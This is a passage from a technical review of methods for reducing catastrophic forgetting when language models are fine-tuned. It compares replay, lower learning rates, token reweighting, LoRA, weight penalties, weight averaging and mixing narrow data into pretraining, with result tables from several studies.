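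Trials on a smaller related model with 4 billion weights compared training with and without the model's own chat answers mixed in. Without them, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 88.7% to 86.1%, and its score on the GSM8K math test fell from 85.8% to 81.7%. With them, the instruction-following score was 88.2%, but the GSM8K score was still only 81.1%. The replay text consisted of conversations and instructions, so it appears to have protected the abilities it exercised but not mathematics. The evidence is weak, because Drayson changed the learning rate and other settings between trials and warns against reading them as controlled comparisons. If the result holds up, the choice of replay data affects which abilities the model keeps.

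### Gains on the new task

Replay sometimes improves performance on the new data, even though it takes up training steps that could have gone to that data. Bethune and colleagues saw this in some runs with little new text, such as 900,000 tokens of company emails, where mixing in a small share of old data lowered the loss on unseen emails.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on a total of 4 billion tokens, almost all of it general web text. The target data was 4 million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instructions with answers, repeated many times. When they replayed pretraining data during fine-tuning, they shortened pretraining by the same number of steps, so every run used the same amount of computation.

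The paper expresses the gain from replay as data efficiency. A value of 1.5 means ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.5 times as much target data to reach the same loss on unseen target text. Replay during fine-tuning gave 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code, although a figure caption assigns the 1.87 to mathematics. Code benefited least and tolerated the least replay, probably because the general web text contained almost no code.

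The learning-rate schedule made a larger difference than replay. Kotha and Liang also tried mid-training, which uses a single schedule that keeps the learning rate high for most of the run and lowers it over the last tenth. Putting the target data at the end of the run raised data efficiency by 2.8 to 9.9 times compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even without replay. Outsiders cannot easily do this because developers normally release a model only after lowering the learning rate. Kotha and Liang urge developers to also release the version from before that step.

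With this stronger baseline, they searched over schedules with two stages. Two numbers define each schedule: α, the share of the target data kept for stage 2, and ρ, the share of old data in stage 2. Suppose a share γ of all training steps goes to target data. Then

length of stage 2 = αγ / (1 − ρ)

as a share of the whole run. In these experiments the model read the 4 million target tokens 32 times, so γ was about 1/32, or 3.1%. If all the target data goes into stage 2 and half of that stage is replay, stage 2 takes up 6.25% of the run. If half the target data moves to stage 1, stage 2 shrinks to 3.1%, and target data makes up about 1.6% of stage 1.

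| Target data | Best replay, all target data in stage 2 | Best schedule overall |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The figures are data efficiencies compared with mid-training without replay. For code, replay alone did as well as any schedule. For mathematics and instructions, moving some target data into stage 1 helped further, and replay then mattered less. In the code experiments, when three quarters of the target data was in stage 1, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt slightly. Both replay and early exposure also reduced forgetting of the web text.

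Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replaying old data might help with a new task. First, the training loss jumps in the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. Second, a model can overfit a small dataset, and old data may keep it from fitting the quirks of a few examples. They illustrate the second reason with a simple linear model in which replay greatly reduced the error caused by noisy data.

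In that linear model, however, penalizing large weights worked better than replay. Weight decay, the equivalent for language models, barely helped in the real training runs. If overfitting is the main cause, a penalty that works better than replay may exist, but nobody has identified it.

They also tested replay on models with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a limited number of recorded demonstrations of people using websites, and it chose the right action 32.86% of the time. Mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. They then continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, a language that makes up about 0.035% of a large public web archive. Replaying general web text raised accuracy on Basque common-sense questions by up to 2%, and the gain was similar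 with 40 million tokens.

The Basque gain is small, but both results came from substitute text with the ordinary next-token loss, the combination that increased forgetting in the Verilog experiment. For these larger models, however, Kotha and Liang report accuracy on the new task, not what the models lost elsewhere. Replay also makes fine-tuning longer if the amount of training on the new data stays the same. If old data makes up a share ρ of the mixture, the number of steps is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ), so a mixture with 75% old data takes four times as long. That is practical for a few million tokens of new data, but much less so for 50 billion.

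## Limiting how far the model moves

Unlike replay, some remedies leave the training data unchanged and keep the model close to its starting point, so they suit anyone who has only the new data. By the curvature formula, smaller movements should cause less forgetting. But a model has to move to learn anything, so these remedies can reduce performance on the new task.

### A lower learning rate

The simplest way to limit how far the model moves is to take smaller steps by lowering the learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the severe forgetting in many earlier studies came at least partly from learning rates that were too high. They fine-tuned language models for up to 20 epochs on about 10,000 examples from the medical benchmark MedCalc. In each example, the model calculates a value, such as a risk score, from a short patient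 note, and the training answers include worked reasoning.

To measure general ability, they averaged the scores on tests of instruction following, grade-school mathematics and Python programming. They always tested the version of the model that did best on the medical task. The table gives average scores in percent for three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

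| Method | Medical, low rate | General, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging with the original weights afterwards | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW (less weight on hard examples) | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
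| TALR (less weight on hard tokens) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the higher rate improved the medical task score by 2.4 points but reduced general ability by 31 points. The gentler settings in the Quora experiment similarly helped an embedding model, although the number of epochs also changed.

The best learning rate depends on the task. When Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on 395,000 mathematics problems, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and the model learned too little at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The higher rate did less harm on multiple-choice tests of common sense and general knowledge than on tests that require a long written answer.

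In the Spanish experiments by Marek and colleagues, lower learning rates reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps. Below a certain rate there was no further benefit, because the weights were already following nearly the same smooth path and smaller steps only slowed training.

The theory in Lin and colleagues' paper has the same feature. For a fixed gain Δ on the new data, they derive an upper limit on the rise in the old loss:

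rise ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged, so a low learning rate reduces forgetting but may not eliminate it. The derivation replaces real training with a simplified update of the model's probabilities, and it gives only an upper bound on forgetting.

One of the models took about 12 epochs at the low learning rate to reach its best medical score. That many passes are practical with ten thousand examples but would be very expensive for a company with 50 billion tokens.

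### Less weight on hard tokens

Lin and colleagues found that most tokens in the medical answers were already easy for the models, which gave them probabilities close to 1. A few were hard, often because they depended on specialised knowledge, such as the factor for converting a dose from one drug to another. Hard tokens have a large loss and cause large updates, so the researchers tried to reduce forgetting by giving them less weight. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

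loss = average of wₜ × (−ln pₜ), with wₜ = pₜ^(1/τ)

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and τ sets how sharply the weight falls as the token gets harder. If τ is 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, while one with probability 0.05 has a weight of only 0.0025. If τ is 2, the weights are 0.95 and 0.22. TALR raises any weight below 0.01 to 0.01, so the model can still learn the hardest tokens.

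The program recomputes the weights for every batch. It sets τ to the median of the examples' average losses, so the weights are more even when the whole batch is hard. With τ fixed at 1, one model reached at most 21.7% on the medical task, compared with 58.3% when τ varied. As training proceeds, hard tokens become easier and gain weight. In one model, almost no tokens had a probability below 0.05 by the second epoch.

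At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 more points of general ability than ordinary fine-tuning but lost about 1.7 points on the medical task. Ordinary fine-tuning at the lower rate did almost as well as this on the medical task and scored 19 points higher on general ability. At the lower rate, TALR gained 2.5 points of general ability but lost 3.3 on the medical task. TALR is therefore mainly useful when a low learning rate isn't practical.

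### When the new facts are unfamiliar

Both remedies did worse when the new data contained facts the model could not have guessed. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In the table, the new-task columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors. The other columns give the average change, in points, on four tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following.

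| Method | Qwen3-4B, new task | Qwen3-4B, old tests | Llama-3-8B, new task | Llama-3-8B, old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | | 52.8 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| Penalty on distance | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Averaging afterwards | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
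| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models learned only about half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. TALR did even worse, probably because the hard tokens it down-weights are the names and dates the model is supposed to learn. Worked medical reasoning is mostly familiar text with a few unfamiliar items, so a method that limits how far the model moves can succeed there and fail on invented biographies. The low-rate runs may also have been too short, since Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate needs proportionally more steps.

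FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, changes the learning rate during training. They prove that, for a single step of plain gradient descent, the rise in the old loss has an upper limit whose main term is proportional to

η × √(loss on the current batch)

A constant learning rate risks the most damage at the start of fine-tuning, when the loss is highest. FINCH divides a base learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss. When that average falls from 4 nats to 0.25, the learning rate quadruples, up to a fixed cap. This is nearly the reverse of the usual schedule, in which the rate rises quickly and then falls. It also fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that a model's internal vectors turn fastest in the first steps of fine-tuning.

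Over two models and three kinds of new data, models trained with FINCH lost a total of 3.9 points on the old tests, compared with 61.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. Gains on some tests offset losses on others in these totals. Llama-3-8B, for example, lost 4.2 points on one common-sense test and gained 2.2 on another. FINCH also worsened the match between Qwen3-4B's stated confidence and its accuracy, though by less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The user still has to search for a good base rate. The proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam, on models of up to 8 billion weights.

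### The disagreement about LoRA

LoRA limits the kind of change that training can make. It freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r) AB

A has r columns and B has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. LoRA was originally meant to save memory, but many people also use it because they expect it to reduce forgetting.

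That expectation comes largely from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), who compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tried LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with programming problems and GSM8K, and forgetting with average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and science. The table gives the main scores in percent.

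| New data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old tests, full | Old tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, up to 20 billion tokens | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

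The new-task scores are the best each method reached, so they don't always come from the same model as the old-test scores. LoRA's old-test score after training on programming questions is for rank 64, and its other scores are for rank 256.

LoRA clearly reduced forgetting when the new data was code. With mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and on the web pages it learned far less. A model that learns less usually forgets less too, so Biderman and colleagues also compared the methods at similar levels of learning. They found that LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, but full fine-tuning had the better one for mathematics. They suggest that mathematics in English is closer to the pretraining data than code is.

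*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well. LoRA still generally forgot less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices, and models with many of these directions forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones.

Marek and colleagues found that a model with 205 million weights learned less mathematics with LoRA and also forgot more, which is the opposite of the usual result. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

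| Study | Model | New data | Learning rate | Test of old abilities | LoRA against full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Code or mathematics, 73 million to 20 billion tokens | Best for each method | Multiple-choice accuracy | Learned less or the same, forgot less or about the same |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 to 4 billion | 10,000 medical calculations | Same for both | Mostly written answers | Learned far less; at the higher rate, forgot less in two models and more in one |
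| Prashant and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | Facts about invented authors | Settings searched for each method | Multiple choice and instruction following | Learned about the same, forgot somewhat less |
| Marek and colleagues | 205 million | 10 million tokens of mathematics | 10⁻⁵ for both | Loss on pretraining text | Learned less, forgot more |

Two of these studies used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, which probably explains why LoRA learned so little in them. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, and at the rates Lin and colleagues used, it hardly learned the medical task. Its low average on the general tests in that study comes mostly from one model, Gemma3-4B, which scored 12.4% at both learning rates. At the higher rate, the other two models averaged 66% on these tests with LoRA and 44% with ordinary fine-tuning.

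A low learning rate doesn't explain why LoRA forgot more in the 205-million-weight model, since slower training should change the model less. Marek and colleagues trained each model until its loss on unseen mathematics began to rise, so the LoRA run may have lasted much longer than the others. The small model may also have had less room to fit new material into a few directions without disturbing old abilities. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

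The measure of forgetting is less likely to explain why the results differ. The loss on old text can rise while multiple-choice answers stay the same, but Han and colleagues also measured loss, and LoRA forgot slightly less than ordinary training at a moderate learning rate. Marek and colleagues ran each method only once, at one learning rate, so their result shows that LoRA can forget more but not that it usually does. In the larger and better-tuned comparisons, LoRA forgets less, by a margin that depends heavily on the data.

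### Penalties on weight change

A penalty can also hold the weights near their original values. The simplest adds the squared distance between the current and original weights to the loss. In the two-weight example, this penalty pulls x and y back equally, although changes in y do almost no harm. Training then ends somewhere on the straight line between the old and new solutions, as it does with early stopping.

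The simple penalty hardly changed the outcome in the medical experiment at the higher rate, but in the experiment with invented authors it reduced the average loss on old tests by 29% to 44%, with almost no reduction in learning. Lin and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which made almost no difference at any of three learning rates.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), by James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, gives each weight its own penalty. They took the idea from neuroscience, where one account of memory holds that the brain makes the connections it needs for old skills harder to change. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes the training loss as

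L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information for that weight, measures how much it matters to the old task:

Fᵢ = average over the old data of (∂ ln p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

If a small change in a weight strongly affects the probability of the right answers on old data, F is large and the weight is hard to move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the formula with probability theory. Training on the old task gives a probability distribution over possible weights, and EWC approximates it by a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve is narrow for weights that the old task tightly constrains and wide for the others.

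Suppose F is 10 for x and 0.1 for y in the two-weight example, the same as the curvature of the old loss. With λ = 1, the penalty is exactly the old loss, and training ends with x at 0.09 and y at 0.91, as it did when the objective included the old loss itself. The match is exact only because the old loss in the example is a bowl whose steep and flat directions line up with the two weights. In a real network, the harm from changing one weight depends on the other weights, and EWC ignores these interactions.

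EWC needs old data because the average in Fᵢ runs over old examples. Averaging over new examples would instead protect the weights that matter for the new task. The training program can compute F once and then discard the old data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that 200 examples gave a stable estimate of F for small image networks. EWC stores two extra numbers for each weight, the weight's F and its old value, or 14 billion numbers for a 7-billion-weight model.

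Someone without the original data can use similar data to estimate how important each weight is. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) does this for LoRA, with a penalty similar to EWC's that applies only to the small matrices LoRA adds. In its experiments, plain LoRA substantially lowered performance on the original domain, and the penalty reduced that loss by about 4 percentage points. Estimating importance from a broader collection of substitute datasets protected the model better. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model then learned less of the new data or learned it more slowly.

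### Averaging with the old weights

Another approach is to let the weights move freely and then pull them part of the way back. Merging after training takes a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models:

θ_merged = β θ_old + (1 − β) θ_new

This method takes almost no compute and needs no data, but its results have been inconsistent. In the medical experiment at the higher rate, it kept far more general ability than any other method but lost about 16 points on the medical task. In the experiment with invented authors, it damaged old abilities more than ordinary fine-tuning.

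Harmon and colleagues merged each of three released models with the model it was adapted from. Mixing in even a little of the original weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B perform worse and OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model, perform much worse. Merging slightly improved the overall performance of OpenThinker-7B, an earlier reasoning model, but also caused moderate forgetting compared with the unmerged version. They conclude that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

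They suggest two reasons. Earlier successes often merged eight or more models, while they merged only two, and their models may have moved unusually far from the originals. Distance matters because the average of two good sets of weights can have a higher loss than either one.

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, average the old and new weights during training, before the weights have moved far. Their method, sequential fine-tuning with averaging (SFA), pauses training at regular intervals, moves the weights part of the way back to their values at the start of the task, and then resumes. It also averages once at the end. Each merge multiplies the distance from the old weights by 1 − β. Four merges with β = 0.16 would halve the distance if there were no training between them (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). Kleiman and colleagues show that each merge is equivalent to a single correction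 with the simple distance penalty, so SFA also treats all weights alike.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, then on three legal tasks, and measured how much mathematics it retained. Raising the total strength of the averaging from 0.25 to 0.75 increased mathematics accuracy from 69.9% to 73.0% and reduced legal accuracy from 91.2% to 88.1%. At 0.90, the model ended 0.4 points below its starting mathematics score and still gained 45.8 points on the legal tasks. SFA retained as much mathematics as a single merge of the same strength after training, and scored 2 points higher on law. Training between merges therefore seems to help, but SFA was only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at a carefully chosen low learning rate.

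SFA also did well against replay. Kleiman and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on four text-classification tasks in turn, giving each method the same total number of tokens. The average final accuracy was 78.4% with SFA, 78.8% with 10% replay and 79.8% with both. SFA took 117.5 seconds, compared with 133.0 for replay. In a LoRA version with a 14-billion-parameter model, SFA scored 79.9%, compared with 78.6% for replay, and used 18.5% less training time on the task they timed. Replay-based methods sometimes did better on smaller models.

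These experiments measure only how well a model retains a task it has just learned by fine-tuning. A company that adapts a general model once needs to preserve more than that, including abilities nobody has thought to test. The models in Harmon and colleagues' comparison had also trained on much more data, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

### Keeping the original model in use

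Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can keep the original, which has forgotten nothing. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use both models to answer each question. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question, that answer and a fixed instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response. The method needs no further training, so it also works for models that other people have already fine-tuned.

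They tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models: eight for mathematics, eight for programming and three for estimating the nutritional content of meals. The table gives some of the scores in percent, averaged over each group.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Programming problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Following format rules in mathematics answers | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
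| Mathematics in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the language of a meal description | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising that a question is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

Fine-tuning lowered the general scores by 33.2 points on average, or about 24 points without the two nutrition tests at the bottom of the table. Strict instruction following, the third row, fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One fine-tuned model solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R when the question asked for only lowercase letters. These failures don't prove that the models had lost the knowledge. A nutrition model, for example, gave a carbohydrate figure for "Hello, world!" because it had learned to answer everything that way.

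Using both models kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the general ability lost. The pair could also give answers that drew on both abilities, such as a good nutritional estimate in the user's language, which neither model did reliably alone. Tang and colleagues found that the original model attended more to the fine-tuned model's answer on food questions (37%) than on others (15%), so it seems to use that answer selectively.

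Instruction following recovered least in the smaller mathematics models. The original 7-billion-weight model often returned only the final answer in a box and ignored the other format rules, which left it 7.5 points below its earlier score. For models with 32 billion weights, the gap was 1.8 points. The original model can also reject or spoil a correct answer, which probably explains the small losses in mathematics and programming.

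The main drawback is the extra computation at run time. Two models answer every question in turn, and the second must also read the first one's answer. The user waits longer and the operator's costs rise on every request, whereas a better training method adds expense only once. Two separate models also need about twice the memory, though a LoRA version could share the frozen weights with the original.

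The second model can be different from the one that was fine-tuned. Tang and colleagues gave the answers of a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much stronger commercial model. Gemini's average error on the nutrition test then fell from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than the error of either model alone.

The method passes written answers between models, so it can't repair an embedding. A chemistry group could still keep the original model for its existing prediction programs and use the adapted one only for the new property. It would have to compute and store two vectors for every molecule, but its old programs would keep working as before.

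## Putting the narrow data into pretraining from the start

Replay, penalties and low learning rates all act after pretraining, when the model still has to change a good deal to learn the narrow data. A developer who controls pretraining can also spread the small dataset thinly through the whole run and then fine-tune on it as usual. Fine-tuning then starts from a model that has already learned much of the material, so the weights don't have to move as far. By the curvature formula, a shorter move should do less damage to other abilities.

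### Specialised pretraining

In 2026, researchers at a company that sells data curation tested this idea under the name specialised pretraining. If a share δ of T pretraining tokens comes from a dataset of D tokens, the model reads that dataset

passes = δT / D

times. The researchers used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each: music in a text notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with δ set to 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5%, and a baseline on general text alone. At 5%, the model read the narrow set 33 times.

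They then fine-tuned every model on the narrow set alone, searching over learning rates and stopping each run when the loss on unseen examples began to rise. The table compares specialised pretraining with the baseline after this fine-tuning. The third column gives how many times more pretraining tokens the baseline needed to reach the same loss. The last column gives the share of the gap between the baseline and a model with 3 billion weights that specialised pretraining closed.

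| Domain | Reduction in domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A 2% reduction on a loss of 1.5 nats is only 0.03 nats. The saving in tokens looks much larger because the loss falls slowly late in pretraining. The researchers also report that the small model beats the larger one "on domains far from web text", but it did so only on proofs. On four-option questions, the largest gains in accuracy were 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

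Narrow data hardly affected the loss on general text at the end of pretraining when it made up 5% or less of the mix, but 10% clearly raised it. During fine-tuning, the baseline's general loss rose further because it started with a higher loss on the narrow data and needed more training to reduce it. In the chemistry experiment, models with a larger share of chemistry in pretraining finished with lower losses on both chemistry and general text. The researchers measured retention only by general loss, so the experiment does not show which facts or skills the models kept.

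### Why repetition does less harm in a mixture

During fine-tuning, the loss on unseen narrow text began to rise after about five passes over the training text. It seems odd that a model could train on that same training text 33 times in pretraining and still overfit less when fine-tuning began.

Unlike fine-tuning, pretraining mixes the narrow data with general text, which makes up 95% of the tokens in each step when the narrow share is 5%. Memorising a particular tune requires changes that help with nothing else, and any change that raises the loss on general text produces an opposing gradient in the same run. The general data therefore play the role of the old loss in the two-weight example, whereas in fine-tuning nothing opposes memorisation. Repeats are also far apart, since at a 5% share the model returns to the same passage only about once every 6 billion tokens.

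At the same loss on the training examples, models pretrained with the narrow data mixed in had a lower loss on unseen examples. This suggests that early mixing reduces overfitting as well as giving fine-tuning a head start.

They also tested whether replay could replace early mixing, by adding 10% or 20% general text to the music data during fine-tuning. The 10% share helped the baseline, but the baseline still learned music less well than the model with early mixing and no replay. At every replay share, early mixing gave the lower music loss. These results cover only how well the models learned music, so they do not show that early mixing protects general abilities better than replay does. The two methods can also be combined.

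### When early mixing stops helping

Mixing in the narrow data early helps most when the rest of the pretraining data contains little similar text. In one experiment, researchers pretrained models of 160 million weights on English and Japanese text, with or without some translated sentence pairs, and then fine-tuned all of them on translation. Including the pairs early reduced the final loss by about 2% when a tenth of the ordinary text was Japanese and by about 5% when only a thousandth was.

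Predicting the benefit beforehand is harder. Five standard measures of the distance between datasets all tracked the gain in the translation experiment, but none ranked music, proofs and chemistry correctly. One measure, based on how easily a classifier could tell two datasets apart, had a correlation of +0.90 with the gain in the translation experiment and −0.98 across the three domains. Three domains are too few for a firm correlation, but the failure is a reason not to rely on easily computed measures such as token counts to decide where early mixing is worthwhile.

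The benefit of early mixing is more clearly limited when the narrow dataset is small. The researchers repeated the music experiment with datasets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion pretraining tokens, early mixing still helped at both sizes, but by 120 billion the benefit had shrunk, and in some cases early mixing did harm. Even if narrow data makes up only 0.1% of a 200-billion-token run, the model trains on a 3-million-token dataset about 67 times.

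For the 30-million-token music set, adding the data late worked better than mixing it in from the start. The researchers trained a model on 180 billion tokens of general text, then on 20 billion more, of which 1% was music. They attribute the worse result of early mixing to repetition in the longer runs, but 1% of 20 billion and 0.1% of 200 billion are both 200 million tokens, or about seven passes through the set. Adding the music late still worked better at the same number of passes, so their advice to add narrow data as early as possible does not hold for small sets.

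The best share also falls as pretraining gets longer. With under 30 billion tokens, 10% music worked best, but by 200 billion the best shares were between 2% and 5%. The researchers model the loss on unseen narrow text as

loss(T) = A·T^(−a) + C + G·T^g

The first two terms describe the loss on the training examples, which falls towards C. The last term is the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on unseen examples, which keeps growing with repetition. The constants depend on the share of narrow data, and a larger share makes the gap grow faster. A fit to runs with shares up to 5% correctly predicted that a 10% run would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. A developer could therefore use a few trial runs to choose a share.

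The evidence on model size conflicts. In the music experiment, the gain from early mixing grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights, perhaps because larger models memorise a small dataset more easily during fine-tuning. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for exposure therapy, a related method that occasionally replaces an ordinary batch with one from data the model will train on heavily later. Models with plenty of capacity for the later data needed little or no early exposure. The results may differ because the music experiment concerns overfitting to scarce data, while the exposure therapy result concerns a model's remaining capacity for a second body of data.

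### What survives the next fine-tune

Specialised pretraining protects a model's general ability while it learns a narrow subject, but the model may forget that subject if someone else later fine-tunes it for another purpose. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models with 135 million and 1 billion weights.

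Each model trained in three stages. It first pretrained on 10 or 20 billion tokens, almost all web text. It then trained on up to 300 million tokens of music or of instructions with answers, and finally on 200 million tokens from a different collection, such as chemistry. In some runs, part or all of the second-stage data also appeared once during pretraining. The researchers call this early exposure.

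When music was the second training stage and chemistry the third, early exposure to the music barely changed the music loss right after the second stage, in which the researchers trained every model until it stopped improving. But after the chemistry training, models whose pretraining included more of the music had a lower music loss. Testing the models only after the second stage would have missed this benefit.

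The models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model trained on the music exactly once. They varied how much of the music was in pretraining rather than the second stage. Moving more of it into pretraining raised the music loss immediately after the second stage but lowered it after the chemistry training.

They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, which is true for someone who cares about both results. For retention alone, however, they describe the loss as falling consistently as more music moved into pretraining, which would favour putting all or nearly all of it there. A company would also normally use many more passes than one in its second stage, so the best split could be different in practice.

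Feng and colleagues then tried many learning rates and other settings at both later stages, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between retaining the second-stage data and learning the third. At 135 million weights, early exposure improved this trade-off in all four combinations of data. At 1 billion weights, it helped when the second stage was music or a newer, more varied instruction set, but made no noticeable difference with an older instruction set. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a closely related conference paper, reports the same kind of benefit when capability data make up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture. Its experiments are too similar to these to count as independent confirmation.

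The team also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on chemistry and measured its forgetting on 50,000 of the instruction examples. It forgot the least on familiar examples, meaning those the original pretrained model already did well on. Among examples on which the instruction-trained model had done equally well, it forgot about a quarter as much on the familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. Familiar examples may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled runs, but it extends the pattern to a larger model.

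### Dropout and replay in the second stage

Early exposure can be combined with other protections. Feng and colleagues also replayed web text and applied dropout while the model was learning the second-stage data. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the model cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.

In the 135-million-weight models, 1% replay and dropout each improved retention beyond early exposure alone. At 1 billion weights, dropout still helped, but replay at either 1% or 10% barely improved retention of music. This agrees with Kotha and Liang's finding that replay matters less once pretraining includes some target data. Replay helped the larger models retain general web text, while dropout often hurt that retention, so the best setting depends on which old ability the developer wants to keep.

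In the small models, early exposure improved results whether the second stage used LoRA or full fine-tuning, so LoRA was not a substitute for it. Full fine-tuning generally gave the better trade-off, which adds to the evidence that LoRA protects less against forgetting in small models.

### A proposed explanation

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with the same kind of simplified network that Springer and colleagues used, which learns strong features first. They divide features into three groups. Features in the first group have the same strength in all three stages. Those in the second are shared but need different strengths at different stages, so the stages' requirements conflict. Those in the third, the specialised features, appear only in the second-stage data.

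If pretraining includes none of the second-stage data, the network doesn't learn the specialised features. It can't learn them later either, because each update to a feature is proportional to the feature's current strength, which is zero. The second stage can then lower its loss only by changing the contested features, and the third stage changes them again. If pretraining includes a share α of the second-stage data, a specialised feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ. If αβ is large enough, the network learns the feature. The third-stage data don't involve that feature, so their gradient along it is zero and the third stage leaves it unchanged.

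The idea is plausible, but the formal version does not work as stated. The proof needs the mixed network to learn the specialised features ahead of the contested ones, so αβ must exceed

(1 − α)σ_pre + ασ_post

where σ_pre and σ_post are the strengths that a contested feature needs in the first two stages. Another assumption makes σ_post more than twice β. The second term alone is then more than 2αβ, and no value of α can meet the condition. If the network learned both groups instead, later training would change the contested features as much as it does without early exposure. The model would predict a lower loss at every stage but no reduction in forgetting, which is not the pattern in the experiments.

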